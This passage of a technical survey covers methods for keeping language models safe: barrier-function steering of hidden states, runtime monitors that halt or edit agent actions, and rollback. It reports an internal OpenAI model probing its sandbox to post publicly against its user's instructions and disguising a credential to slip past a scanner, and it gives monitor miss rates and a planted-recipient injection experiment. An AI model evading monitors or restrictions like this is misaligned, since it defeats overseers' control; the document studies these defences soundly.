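$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

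It then replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u^*$, and the later layers compute the next token from the replacement.

As a one-dimensional example, let $b(h) = 1 - h$, so that states up to 1 are safe, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. The gradient is $-1$, so the constraint reduces to $u \le 0.5\,(1 - h_t)$.

| Previous state | Proposed state | Proposed motion | Largest motion allowed | State after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
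| 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | +0.2 | −0.25 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 1.3 |

In the top row, the update returns the state to the safe set. It moves the state back past its starting point because the software evaluates the condition at 1.1, where $b$ is negative and must therefore rise. In the middle row, the previous state was already outside the safe set, and the corrected state is still outside. In the bottom row, the state is returning fast enough to satisfy the condition, so the update leaves it at 1.3. Tran and colleagues confirm that one correction may not restore safety. A larger $\alpha$ would help in the middle row, where $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.8.

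Anyone implementing the method should work from the quadratic program, because the general solution in the paper's appendix has a sign reversed under the paper's definition of the brackets. As written, that solution would leave the top row's proposed motion uncorrected.

### Merging several barriers

Solving the program for many barriers is slow, so BarrierSteer normally merges them into one function:

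$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}.$$

$B$ is smooth and never exceeds the smallest $b_k$, so $B(h) \ge 0$ implies that every barrier is satisfied. With a single merged constraint, the closed formula for $u^*$ applies.

The merged function can be far stricter than the barriers it combines. If all $K$ barriers have the same value $c$, then $B = c - \ln K / \kappa$. In the main experiments, which used four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, this puts $B$ about 0.014 below $c$. Another experiment merged 14 barriers, each trained on one category of harm, with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, which puts $B$ about 264 below $c$. Unless the individual scores are in the hundreds, a single negative barrier is then enough to require a very large rise in $B$.

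On Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% without steering to 4.7% with an average single barrier and 0.86% with the merged barrier. Tran and colleagues attribute the last result to the small $\kappa$, which they say takes more categories into account. Enforcing all 14 barriers with the exact quadratic program gave 1.8%, so combining barriers helps. But merging them with $\kappa = 50$, which is much closer to the true minimum, gave 7.6%, worse than an average single barrier. The 0.86% figure is therefore probably due partly to the force of the correction. Tran and colleagues report no over-refusal or accuracy figures for this experiment.

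### Attack success, usefulness and speed

The main tests used 80 harmful behaviours absent from the training data. Each pair in the table gives the figure without BarrierSteer, then with it. "Known attacks" are the nine kinds used in training. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that defeat the model while its defence is running. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K score |
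|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The closest earlier method, SaP, also treats a classifier's boundary as a constraint on hidden states. Its safe set is a polytope, a region with flat faces, and SaP moves an unsafe state towards it with up to 100 steps of gradient descent per token. Known attacks succeeded against SaP in 5.4% to 23.9% of cases, depending on the model.

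Part of BarrierSteer's advantage comes from its curved boundary. In the 14-category experiment, replacing the neural barriers with linear ones raised the harmful rate from 0.86% to 2.9%. The direction of the correction also matters. In a test on Gemma, the same barrier determined only when to apply a fixed correction, and known attacks still succeeded in 12.5% to 18.2% of cases.

The results against known attacks are strong, but the classifier that judged the responses also labelled the training data. An attack success rate of zero means this classifier found no harmful responses, and an incoherent reply would presumably pass too. Results also vary between training runs. On Ministral, the reported mean and spread for the AutoDAN attack imply that four of five trained sets of barriers stopped every attempt and the fifth let through 32.5%.

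Adaptive attacks are the better test of a defence that attackers know about, and their success here depends heavily on $\alpha$. Tran and colleagues say that they used $\alpha = 0.01$ for their main results, but only the Qwen2 figures match that setting, while those for the other three models match the figures their appendix gives for $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than without the defence, and 61.3% of the time on Ministral. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 on Qwen2 cut adaptive success to 2.7%, but the model then refused 76.9% of harmless prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

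The paper describes performance on mathematics as maintained, but Qwen2's GSM8K score nearly halved. The score fell about as far at $\alpha = 0.001$ and with three other steering methods, so the cause may be something these evaluations share rather than the barrier itself.

BarrierSteer's clearest advantage is speed. Its correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP. Generating a whole set of responses from Qwen2 took 39.4 seconds with BarrierSteer, 102 with SaP and 35.3 without steering.

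### Controlling the first token

BarrierSteer's theorem covers a single correction and assumes $\dot h = u$, meaning that the correction alone determines how the hidden state changes. This only roughly describes a transformer, which computes the next token's state at layer 20 afresh from the text. A correction at that layer can affect the next token's state there only through the token the model writes, whereas a braking car starts its next moment from its new position and speed.

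Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, started from a fuller model of the transformer. Their "time" is depth: as the tokens' vectors pass from layer to layer, attention and the feedforward layers push them along, and the researchers treat this as continuous motion. They add one token at the front of the prompt and let a controller steer its vector as it likes. The other tokens follow their usual dynamics. The last token's vector $y_k$ determines the next word, so safety depends on

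$$b = \gamma - \mathrm{tox}(y_k),$$

where tox is a classifier's toxicity score and $\gamma$ is the highest score allowed.

The controller sets the velocity of the first token. Through attention, the first token's position affects the velocity of the last one, so the input $u$ doesn't appear in $\dot b$ at all. The driver in the earlier example has the same problem, since braking changes the car's speed and only then its distance from the wall. The remedy is also similar. Silvestre and colleagues define

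$$b_1 = \dot b + \alpha b$$

and require $\dot b_1 \ge -\alpha_1 b_1$, which does involve $u$. If $b_1$ starts non-negative, this keeps it so, and $b_1 \ge 0$ is just the original barrier condition. The extra requirement plays the part of the braking distance.

The controller can meet the condition only if the first token can influence the last one in a direction that changes the toxicity score. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given layer and state, attention transmits movement in every direction for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions are weights that make a certain determinant zero, and they have measure zero because the determinant is an analytic function of the weights and is not identically zero. The score must also change in some direction.

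*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, summarises the result as holding for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions can differ from state to state, so a typical choice of weights may still fail in some states. For comparison, the expression $p - y$, with a weight $p$ and a state $y$, is non-zero in any given state for every $p$ but one, yet each $p$ makes it zero in some state. A deployed model has one set of weights and passes through many states, so somebody has to check that the result holds in those states.

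### What a prescribed margin adds

A barrier function lets the state come arbitrarily close to the edge. In practice, the score may be slightly wrong there, or a small disturbance may push the state across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, published in October, keep the same transformer model but require $b$ to stay above a margin $\varepsilon$. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin. One version is

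$$V(b) = \ln\frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}, \qquad b > \varepsilon.$$

They also choose a target clearance $b_c$ above $\varepsilon$ and require

$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(b) - V(b_c)\big), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Below the target, the penalty must fall, so $b$ must rise. Above the target, the condition lets $b$ decline at a limited rate. The condition can't require the penalty to decay to zero, because toxicity scores are never negative and $b$ therefore can't exceed $\gamma$.

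If the starting state satisfies the theorem's conditions, $b$ never falls below the smaller of its starting value and $b_c$. The penalty stays finite, so the state can't reach the margin. The filter is again a quadratic program with a single constraint and has a closed-form solution.

With the experiment's settings ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $b_c = 0.3$, $\beta = 2$), a state at $b = 0.2$ must move away from the edge at a rate of at least 0.115. An ordinary barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$ would let it move towards the edge at a rate of up to 0.2.

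The margin can absorb a known error in the score. The theory requires a smooth classifier, but many real classifiers aren't smooth, so an operator may have to use a smooth approximation. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves at least 0.06 on the original. Singh and colleagues also calculate how large a disturbance to the controller's input can be before the filter's guarantee no longer holds.

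The filter was tested on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. The toxicity score depended on the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. The system was small enough that the theorem's conditions on the weights could be verified.

| Measure | Ordinary barrier | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the edge, 150 trials | 0.080 | 0.340 |
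| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that crossed the edge | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the margin of 0.1 | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Average control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the edge under a disturbance of up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the edge under a disturbance of up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The state stays much further from the edge, but the control effort rises by a factor of 56. Two of the 150 undisturbed trials breached the margin, although the theorem rules this out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the controller reacts too slowly near the margin, where the required correction changes very quickly, because their simulation updates it only at intervals. They haven't yet confirmed this with smaller intervals. Under the larger disturbance, the margin prevented few of the crossings.

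### Between the theorem and a deployed model

Silvestre and colleagues write that their change to the architecture is enough to ensure that the output never becomes toxic. Singh and colleagues use the same model of a transformer but rightly make a much narrower claim. Their guarantees are about that model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

The most basic problem is that the barrier is learned. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, because their training data are finite, there are far too many possible states to cover, and a state that looks safe at layer 20 may still lead to unsafe text. They argue that an approximate safe set is still useful, since other researchers have found hidden-state classifiers good enough for production systems. Operators can also train a new barrier for each new kind of harm. These are fair arguments for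 using the method as a defence, but they don't make the theorem a guarantee against harmful text.

A learned barrier doesn't solve the problem of hidden motives either. BarrierSteer's labels come from running a classifier on responses, so its barriers learn to predict that classifier's output. Training a barrier against deliberate underperformance would require examples correctly labelled as deliberate.

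The control guarantee covers continuous motion through the layers in a single pass, but the model generates separate tokens, each with its own pass. Each pass begins from a new state, which must satisfy the starting conditions again. Between passes, random sampling can also pick a harmful token even when the final state scores as safe. Singh and colleagues list sampling among their model's omissions, and Tran and colleagues avoided it in their experiments by always taking the most likely token.

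The theorems also allow corrections of any size. The size of a correction is the shortfall divided by the strength of the controller's influence, so it grows without limit as that influence weakens. An actual controller's input is bounded, so the constraint may have no solution. Large corrections can also push a hidden state into regions it never reached in training, which may partly explain why strong steering made Qwen2 worse at ordinary tasks.

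The controller has no immediate influence on the toxicity score in states where the score's slope is zero. On a closed surface such as a sphere, any smooth score has such states, including its highest and lowest points. Singh and colleagues therefore exclude the neighbourhood of these points from the region where their theorem applies, and the guarantee ends if the state leaves that region.

A prompt can also start outside the set of admissible states. In the two-token experiment, a start at $b = 0.2$ is admissible only if $b$ is rising at 0.115 or faster, and a start at or below 0.1 is never admissible. Singh and colleagues simulated only admissible starts, but a jailbreak may well start outside the set, since its author is trying to make a harmful continuation likely. The software can check the starting condition before it generates anything, but Singh and colleagues don't say what it should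 do with a prompt that fails.

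## Halting when an invariant fails

The simplest response to a prompt or step that fails a check is to stop. Stopping requires neither a corrected step nor a second policy to take over. Whether it is enough depends on the rule. Computer scientists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by halting long before anyone applied the idea to language models.

### What stopping can enforce

Fred Schneider, who had defined safety properties with Bowen Alpern, later studied a monitor that watches a program but has no information about what the program will do next. Whenever the program attempts an action, the monitor must either allow it at once or end the run. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) restates his result that such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties.

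Here, a monitor enforces a rule if every run it outputs satisfies the rule (soundness) and every run that already satisfied the rule passes through unchanged (transparency). Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked every action would count as enforcing the refund rule.

A *truncation automaton* is the formal version of Schneider's monitor. It has a set of states $Q$, a starting state and a partial function

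$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \rightharpoonup Q,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of possible actions. If $\delta$ gives a next state for the requested action, the action goes ahead. If $\delta$ is undefined there, the run ends. For the refund rule a single state $q$ is enough, provided the monitor can read the payment record. The value of $\delta(q, \mathtt{refund}(o,c,a))$ is $q$ when $c = \mathrm{paid}(o)$ and undefined otherwise, and every other action leads back to $q$. In the violating trace, the lookup goes ahead, and the run ends at the call `refund(1182, 9052, 40)`, before any money moves.

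Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can do more than stop. Their *edit automaton* can be written as a function that replaces each requested action with a finite sequence of actions:

$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q \times \Sigma^*.$$

The sequence may contain only the requested action, nothing (suppression), or actions the program never requested (insertion). An edit automaton could drop the refund to card 9052 and let the agent continue, or replace it with `escalate(1182)`.

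An edit automaton can also enforce rules that a truncation automaton, which can only stop the run, can't. Suppose the shop requires a refund for every order that the agent cancels. If a truncation automaton allows the call `cancel(1182)`, the run may end without a refund, which breaks soundness. If it stops the run, it may cut off an agent that was about to issue the refund, which breaks transparency. An edit automaton can hold back the cancellation and output both actions once the agent calls `refund`. If the agent never calls `refund`, the order is never cancelled and the rule still holds.

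A monitor that can hold back actions without limit can enforce the *infinite renewal* properties, which include every safety property and some liveness properties. An infinite run satisfies an infinite renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Ligatti and colleagues also found an enforceable corner case outside this class, in which only one valid continuation remains and the monitor can complete the run itself.

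### Actions outside the monitor's control

A monitor can delay an action only if the agent can continue without its result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. The shop has the same problem if the warehouse answers `cancel(1182)` by reporting whether the parcel has left, and the agent needs that answer to work out the refund. The monitor can't get the answer without cancelling the order, so it can no longer enforce the cancellation rule by delaying the call.

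Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by whether the monitor can block them and whether it can insert them:

| | Monitor can insert it | Monitor can't insert it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can block it** | Controllable: opening a file | Suppressible: sending an email |
| **Monitor can't block it** | Insertable: a delay before handling a request | Observable: a customer's bank reversing a payment |

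A monitor can halt a run only immediately before an action it can block. If it can neither block nor insert actions, it can enforce only a rule that no run could break. Giving it more control over any action may enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, and never shrinks it.

The order of events therefore matters. If the payment system redirects a refund from a closed card to a newer one, the monitor can observe the redirection but not prevent it, so it has to block the earlier call that names card 4417. This blocks no safe refunds if the payment system redirects every such refund. If it redirects only some of them, the monitor must either let money go to the wrong card or block refunds that would have arrived safely.

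In this theory, the monitor edits a given sequence of requested actions. But when a language model's call is blocked, the failure becomes part of the model's input and can change every action it requests afterward.

### Four ways to halt a language model

| Form of halting | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off generation | The text in progress | Part of a reply, perhaps already on the customer's screen |
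| Returning no answer | The final result | An unanswered request |
| Blocking one tool call | A single action | A live run, with the refusal in its context |
| Suspending the session | All further steps | The full context, while the outside world moves on |

None of the four reverses a tool call that has already run.

Software can pause a reply while checking whether to block it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether to block the reply or resume it. A false alarm by the classifiers therefore causes a short delay.

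After five failed corrections, interwhen returns no answer, and Ferrando describes RvLLM as retrying or abstaining when a response breaks a rule. Withholding the answer is the least harmful way to halt when the task is a maze, but for the refund agent the harm depends on when the halt happens. If the refund has gone through and the monitor withholds only the confirmation, the customer may reasonably ask again, and the shop could pay twice.

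Coding agents mostly use the third form. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks risky ones. The model is left to find another approach, and repeated blocks eventually trigger a permission prompt for the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, though the user can approve one retry of the exact action denied.

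Suspending a session keeps the most options open, but it depends on somebody reviewing the session carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. Individual requests may be harmless more often, but the gap also suggests that people give less thought to approving individual commands than plans.

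### False alarms over a long run

Halting is expensive when a check is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that one check raises a false alarm, and $n$ the number of checks in a run. If the checks are independent, the probability that a faultless run sets off at least one alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 63%. A monitor that correctly passes 99.9% of harmless steps would therefore stop most faultless runs before they finished. To stop fewer than 5% of them, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 19,500 checks.

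Real checks are rarely independent, because the same features of a task tend to set off the same alarm. Suppose one run in ten involves deleting test data, each check in such a run has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the other runs never set off an alarm. The average rate is still 0.1% per check, but now only about 10% of faultless runs stop. This is better for the shop as a whole but much worse for anyone whose job is deleting test data, since practically all of their runs stop. The average rate alone doesn't show whether false alarms are spread evenly across runs or concentrated in one kind of task.

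Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. Anthropic's tests of auto mode, as reported by gu-log (2026), show that this tradeoff can be steep. The full pipeline clears many of the calls that its first stage flags, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

| Error rate | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
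| Missed violations among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed violations among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real examples, the 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode can also do much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic as saying that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

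These rates help explain why auto mode blocks individual calls. If each alarm ended the run, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would stop 33% of faultless runs with 100 independent tool calls, and 98% of those with 1,000. When an alarm blocks only one call, the model usually just has to find another way to do that step.

Letting a run continue after an alarm gives an agent set on a forbidden action more attempts. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of such attempts and the agent keeps trying. If the first alarm ends the run, the action gets through 17% of the time. If the agent may try five times and the monitor's errors are independent, it gets through 61% of the time. Ending the run after three blocks in a row would lower this to 43%. Independence is a rough assumption here too. A monitor that caught an action once will probably catch an identical attempt, but an agent can also learn from each refusal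 what the monitor misses.

A further problem is that most alarms can be false when violations are rare. If one call in a thousand is a real violation, the full pipeline's rates give about 400 false alarms and 83 correct ones per 100,000 calls. A reviewer who finds five out of six alarms harmless has little reason to read the next one closely.

### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people. A monitor that works this way can't halt a session in progress. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, explains why the company went beyond reviewing finished sessions.

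OpenAI gave some staff access to an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. On one task, its user had told it to post results only to Slack, while the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted publicly. On another task, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it through. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

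Halting can still apply to this problem, because "the agent never works around a restriction" is a safety property and a truncation automaton's state can carry information about the whole run. The hard part is state extraction, because someone or something must recognise the purpose of a series of harmless-looking commands.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. When the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false.

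To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no error rates. The model also doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It calls the first version of the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

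In September, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers using Astra. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as the agent runs but doesn't hold up each call, so OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. In Khoury and Hallé's terms, an action that finishes before the verdict is only observable, so Schneider's guarantee doesn't cover it.

What happens after an alarm depends on the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused task and continue, while a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops. It also warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* adds that the monitor stays active after a user resumes. When API requests carry no lasting record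 of the conversation, the monitor can still raise alerts about them, but it can't join them into a trajectory or pause them automatically.

The system card reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the monitor rated the severity of the model's final turn from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for its predecessor. These flags include both real violations and false alarms. How often a session would pause depends heavily on the threshold. If every flag at severity 3 or above paused the session, and flags were independent, about 47% of runs with 1,000 such turns would pause at least once. The monitor also flagged 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2. If those flags paused the session too, 95% of runs would pause within 20 turns. Severity 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI says the only flags at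 that level so far have been false alarms or have come from synthetic tests.

### When stopping does harm

A truncation automaton never breaks the safety property it enforces, because every prefix of a compliant run is also compliant. If stopping does harm, either it breaks some other rule or the formal model has left something out. Alpern and Schneider's model treats a stopped run as repeating its last state forever. That is accurate enough for a program that edits text, but not for a car, which keeps moving after its controller stops.

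A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to brake, so it is still in the safe set at 30 metres from the wall. If the monitor halts the driving software there and nothing else acts, the car leaves the safe set a quarter of a second later and hits the wall after one and a half seconds. To stop the car, the monitor has to insert a braking action, which it can't do if it can only end the program. Suspending the session to wait for a human doesn't help either, since Ferrando notes that driving and medical robotics can't tolerate delays. Even a car that brakes in time may stop in a traffic lane, where recovering and driving on could have been safer.

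Halted software can also leave a resource locked. Suppose an agent locks the record of order 1182 to change it, and the monitor stops the agent before it releases the lock. Staff and other agents then can't edit the order. Khoury and Hallé show that a monitor can enforce the rule "whoever takes a resource releases it" only if it controls every action from when the resource is taken until it is released. Engineers often avoid the problem with locks that expire after a set time, whether or not the agent releases them. But an expired lock may expose a half-changed record.

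Half-finished transactions are the most likely harm for the online shop. If the monitor stops the agent after `cancel(1182)` but before the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The refund rule still holds, since no refund has gone to the wrong card. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions and that the API offers no general way to resume the conversation. An alert that marks the request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, and the agent's last action may still have gone through. OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions, avoid automatic retries, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

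The shop can prevent this case by replacing the two tools with one that cancels and refunds together, and does neither if either part fails. It can't do this for every pair of actions an agent might take. If an agent emails the customer, changes an address and cancels an order before halting, whoever picks up the case has to work out which of those actions to reverse.

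## Rewinding to an earlier state

Rewinding restores an earlier state of the run and continues from there, so a customer whose refund set off an alarm may still get the money. In the violating trace, the software could return the agent to the end of step 3, just before it called `refund` with card 9052, and let it try again. How well this works depends on how much of the earlier state the software can restore.

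### What has to be restored

The state of an agent's run is spread over four places:

| State | In the refund example | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible transcript | The line "the old card is closed, so I will use 9052" | Delete the text after the restore point |
| Cached attention state | Vectors that the model computed from that line | Cut back or rebuild the cache |
| Tools and databases | A locked order record, a changed address | Cancel the transaction or load a snapshot |
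| Effects in the world | £40 on card 9052, an email the customer has read | Usually impossible |

A transaction is a group of changes that a database either applies together or cancels together, so the shop can undo a half-finished update to an order. A snapshot can cover a whole machine, including its files and running programs. Editing the transcript neither undoes database changes nor restores the machine. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) cite earlier research showing that restoring an agent's conversation doesn't restore the operating system's state. They also cite work on whether an earlier state is still valid to return to once later steps have taken effect. For example, if the shop restored yesterday's copy of its order database, it would erase every order placed since.

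The shop can't take back a payment at will or make a customer forget an email. It can take a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets the old one, such as asking for the £40 back or sending a correction. The refund rule has still been broken, and the compensating action can fail, since the customer may have spent the money.

*Delayed commits* avoid the problem for some actions. The software puts each refund in a queue and sends the money only after the run has passed its checks. Until then, rewinding only requires deleting the refund from the queue. The customer waits longer. The facts may also change in the meantime, so the software should check the rule again before it releases the payment. Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without the result.

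Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring none of it. Suppose the agent refunds £40 to the correct card, 4417, and the software then deletes the refund call from the transcript. The agent may well issue the refund again, and the refund rule won't prevent it, because the second payment also goes to the correct card. The software should therefore keep a log of completed actions through every rewind.

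### A deleted branch can stay in the cache

The cached attention state is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any transcript. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to decide how much of each value to use. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can compute them once and store them in the *KV cache* instead of reprocessing the whole context at every step.

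Hidden states normally hold no record of a run beyond what is in the text. The same is true of the key-value cache only if the model computed it from the current text. Suppose an agent explores a plan, and the application rejects the plan and deletes it from the transcript but continues the session with the same cache. The model still attends to the deleted plan's keys and values, although the plan appears in neither the transcript nor the next request.

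Zhang and Yang define a correct rollback in two layers. Let $L^*$ be the transcript at the restore point, $K'$ the cache after the rollback, and $\kappa(L^*)$ the cache that the model would compute from $L^*$ afresh. Let $f(K, x)$ be the action the agent takes with cache $K$ and new input $x$, when it always picks the most likely token. *Attended-state rollback integrity* requires

$$K' \equiv \kappa(L^*),$$

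and *effect-level rollback consistency* requires

$$f(K', x) = f(\kappa(L^*), x) \quad\text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs at which the agent takes a protected action, such as sending a file. Integrity implies consistency, because the same cache and the same input produce the same action. An agent can pass every test of consistency without integrity if it ignores the leftover plan on the inputs tested. Tests can therefore disprove consistency but can't establish it for every input, whereas an engineer can check integrity by looking at how the software built the cache.

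In the experiment, an agent had to send a confidential report to the recipient named in its policy, `finance-desk`. A rejected branch named a different recipient, `red-canary`, in a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message. The wording ranged from a neutral statement to a direct order. After the rollback, the agent received the same tokens whether the software had kept the old cache or rebuilt it. The experiment tested seven open-weight models on nine such cases each. The right-hand column shows the results when the system prompt also told the model to ignore anything from a rejected branch.

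| Model | Sent to the wrong recipient, old cache | The same, with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The report went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt cache. Even the neutral wording, which gave no order, misdirected the report in 7 of 21 cases. To rule out an effect of the cache's length, Zhang and Yang replaced only the tokens of the planted name with an equal number of neutral ones, and all 25 failures disappeared. The warning probably worked poorly because nothing in the cache marks the old text as rejected.

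In all 63 cases, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the prompt, as expected, because the cached vectors are the ones the model would compute from that text. The figure of 25 in 63 therefore measures how readily these particular models accept a planted recipient and is weak evidence about larger ones. However, the mismatch between cache and transcript doesn't depend on the model, and a model that resisted these nine prompts might still follow a different one.

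The problem also occurs with a feature designed for rollback. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can return an agent's saved state to an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and Yang used this feature, confirmed that the planted recipient was gone from the saved state, and continued with a cache kept from earlier turns. Across five models, the report went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph does not guarantee that it will restore the cache, and the cache behaves as documented, so the fault comes from using the two together.

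The remedy is to restore the cache along with the transcript. The software can rebuild the cache from the remaining text, cut off the entries after the restore point, or load a copy saved earlier. Each method stopped every failure in the four susceptible models. Cutting works because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later tokens. Removing a passage from the middle of a context is harder, because the keys and values of later tokens already depend on that passage.

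Clearing the whole server's cache would also work but would slow down every other user. For a server shared by 64 customers, Zhang and Yang estimate a total delay of about 6.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for restoring one session. Widely used servers such as vLLM avoid the problem because they reuse a cached passage only if the new request contains the same text. Applications that keep a session's cache themselves and add to it are at risk. Whether commercial providers' internal caches have the problem is unknown.

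### How far back to go

Software that can restore an earlier state has to choose which one. interwhen always returns to the point where it forked the model, so the text it checked, including the mistake, stays in the context. The discarded text shouldn't include a completed write call, because write calls wait for the verifiers. The rewind distance never grows in any of the five corrections.

The decoding-time verifier that Zhou and colleagues built goes further back when a nearby correction fails. It translates programs from C to Rust, or from JavaScript to TypeScript, and checks the translation while the model is still writing it. After each complete statement, the software adds any missing closing brackets and runs the compiler. It ignores errors that later code could resolve, such as a function that doesn't exist yet. If the check passes, the software saves a checkpoint. If it fails,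 recovery proceeds in stages:

1. The software returns to the last checkpoint, shows the model the compiler's error message and lets it try the statement again.
2. If the same error persists, the software goes back to the start of the enclosing block, or of the function if no block is open.
3. If the error keeps returning, the software *bails out* of this attempt and hands the unfinished program and its errors to an outer loop, which starts a new translation.

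The process ends when a translation passes or when the model has written 16 tokens for every token of the original program.

Going back further helps because an error may appear long after its cause. In Rust, passing a value to a function can transfer ownership of it, and the program can't use the value afterwards. The line `consume(message)` compiles, but a later line that prints `message` does not, and rewriting that later line can't recover the value. The fix is to change the earlier line to `consume(message.clone())`, which passes a copy. Zhou and colleagues require every checkpoint to be extendable into a program that passes all the checks. Code can compile without meeting this requirement, so the software sometimes has to abandon a checkpoint.

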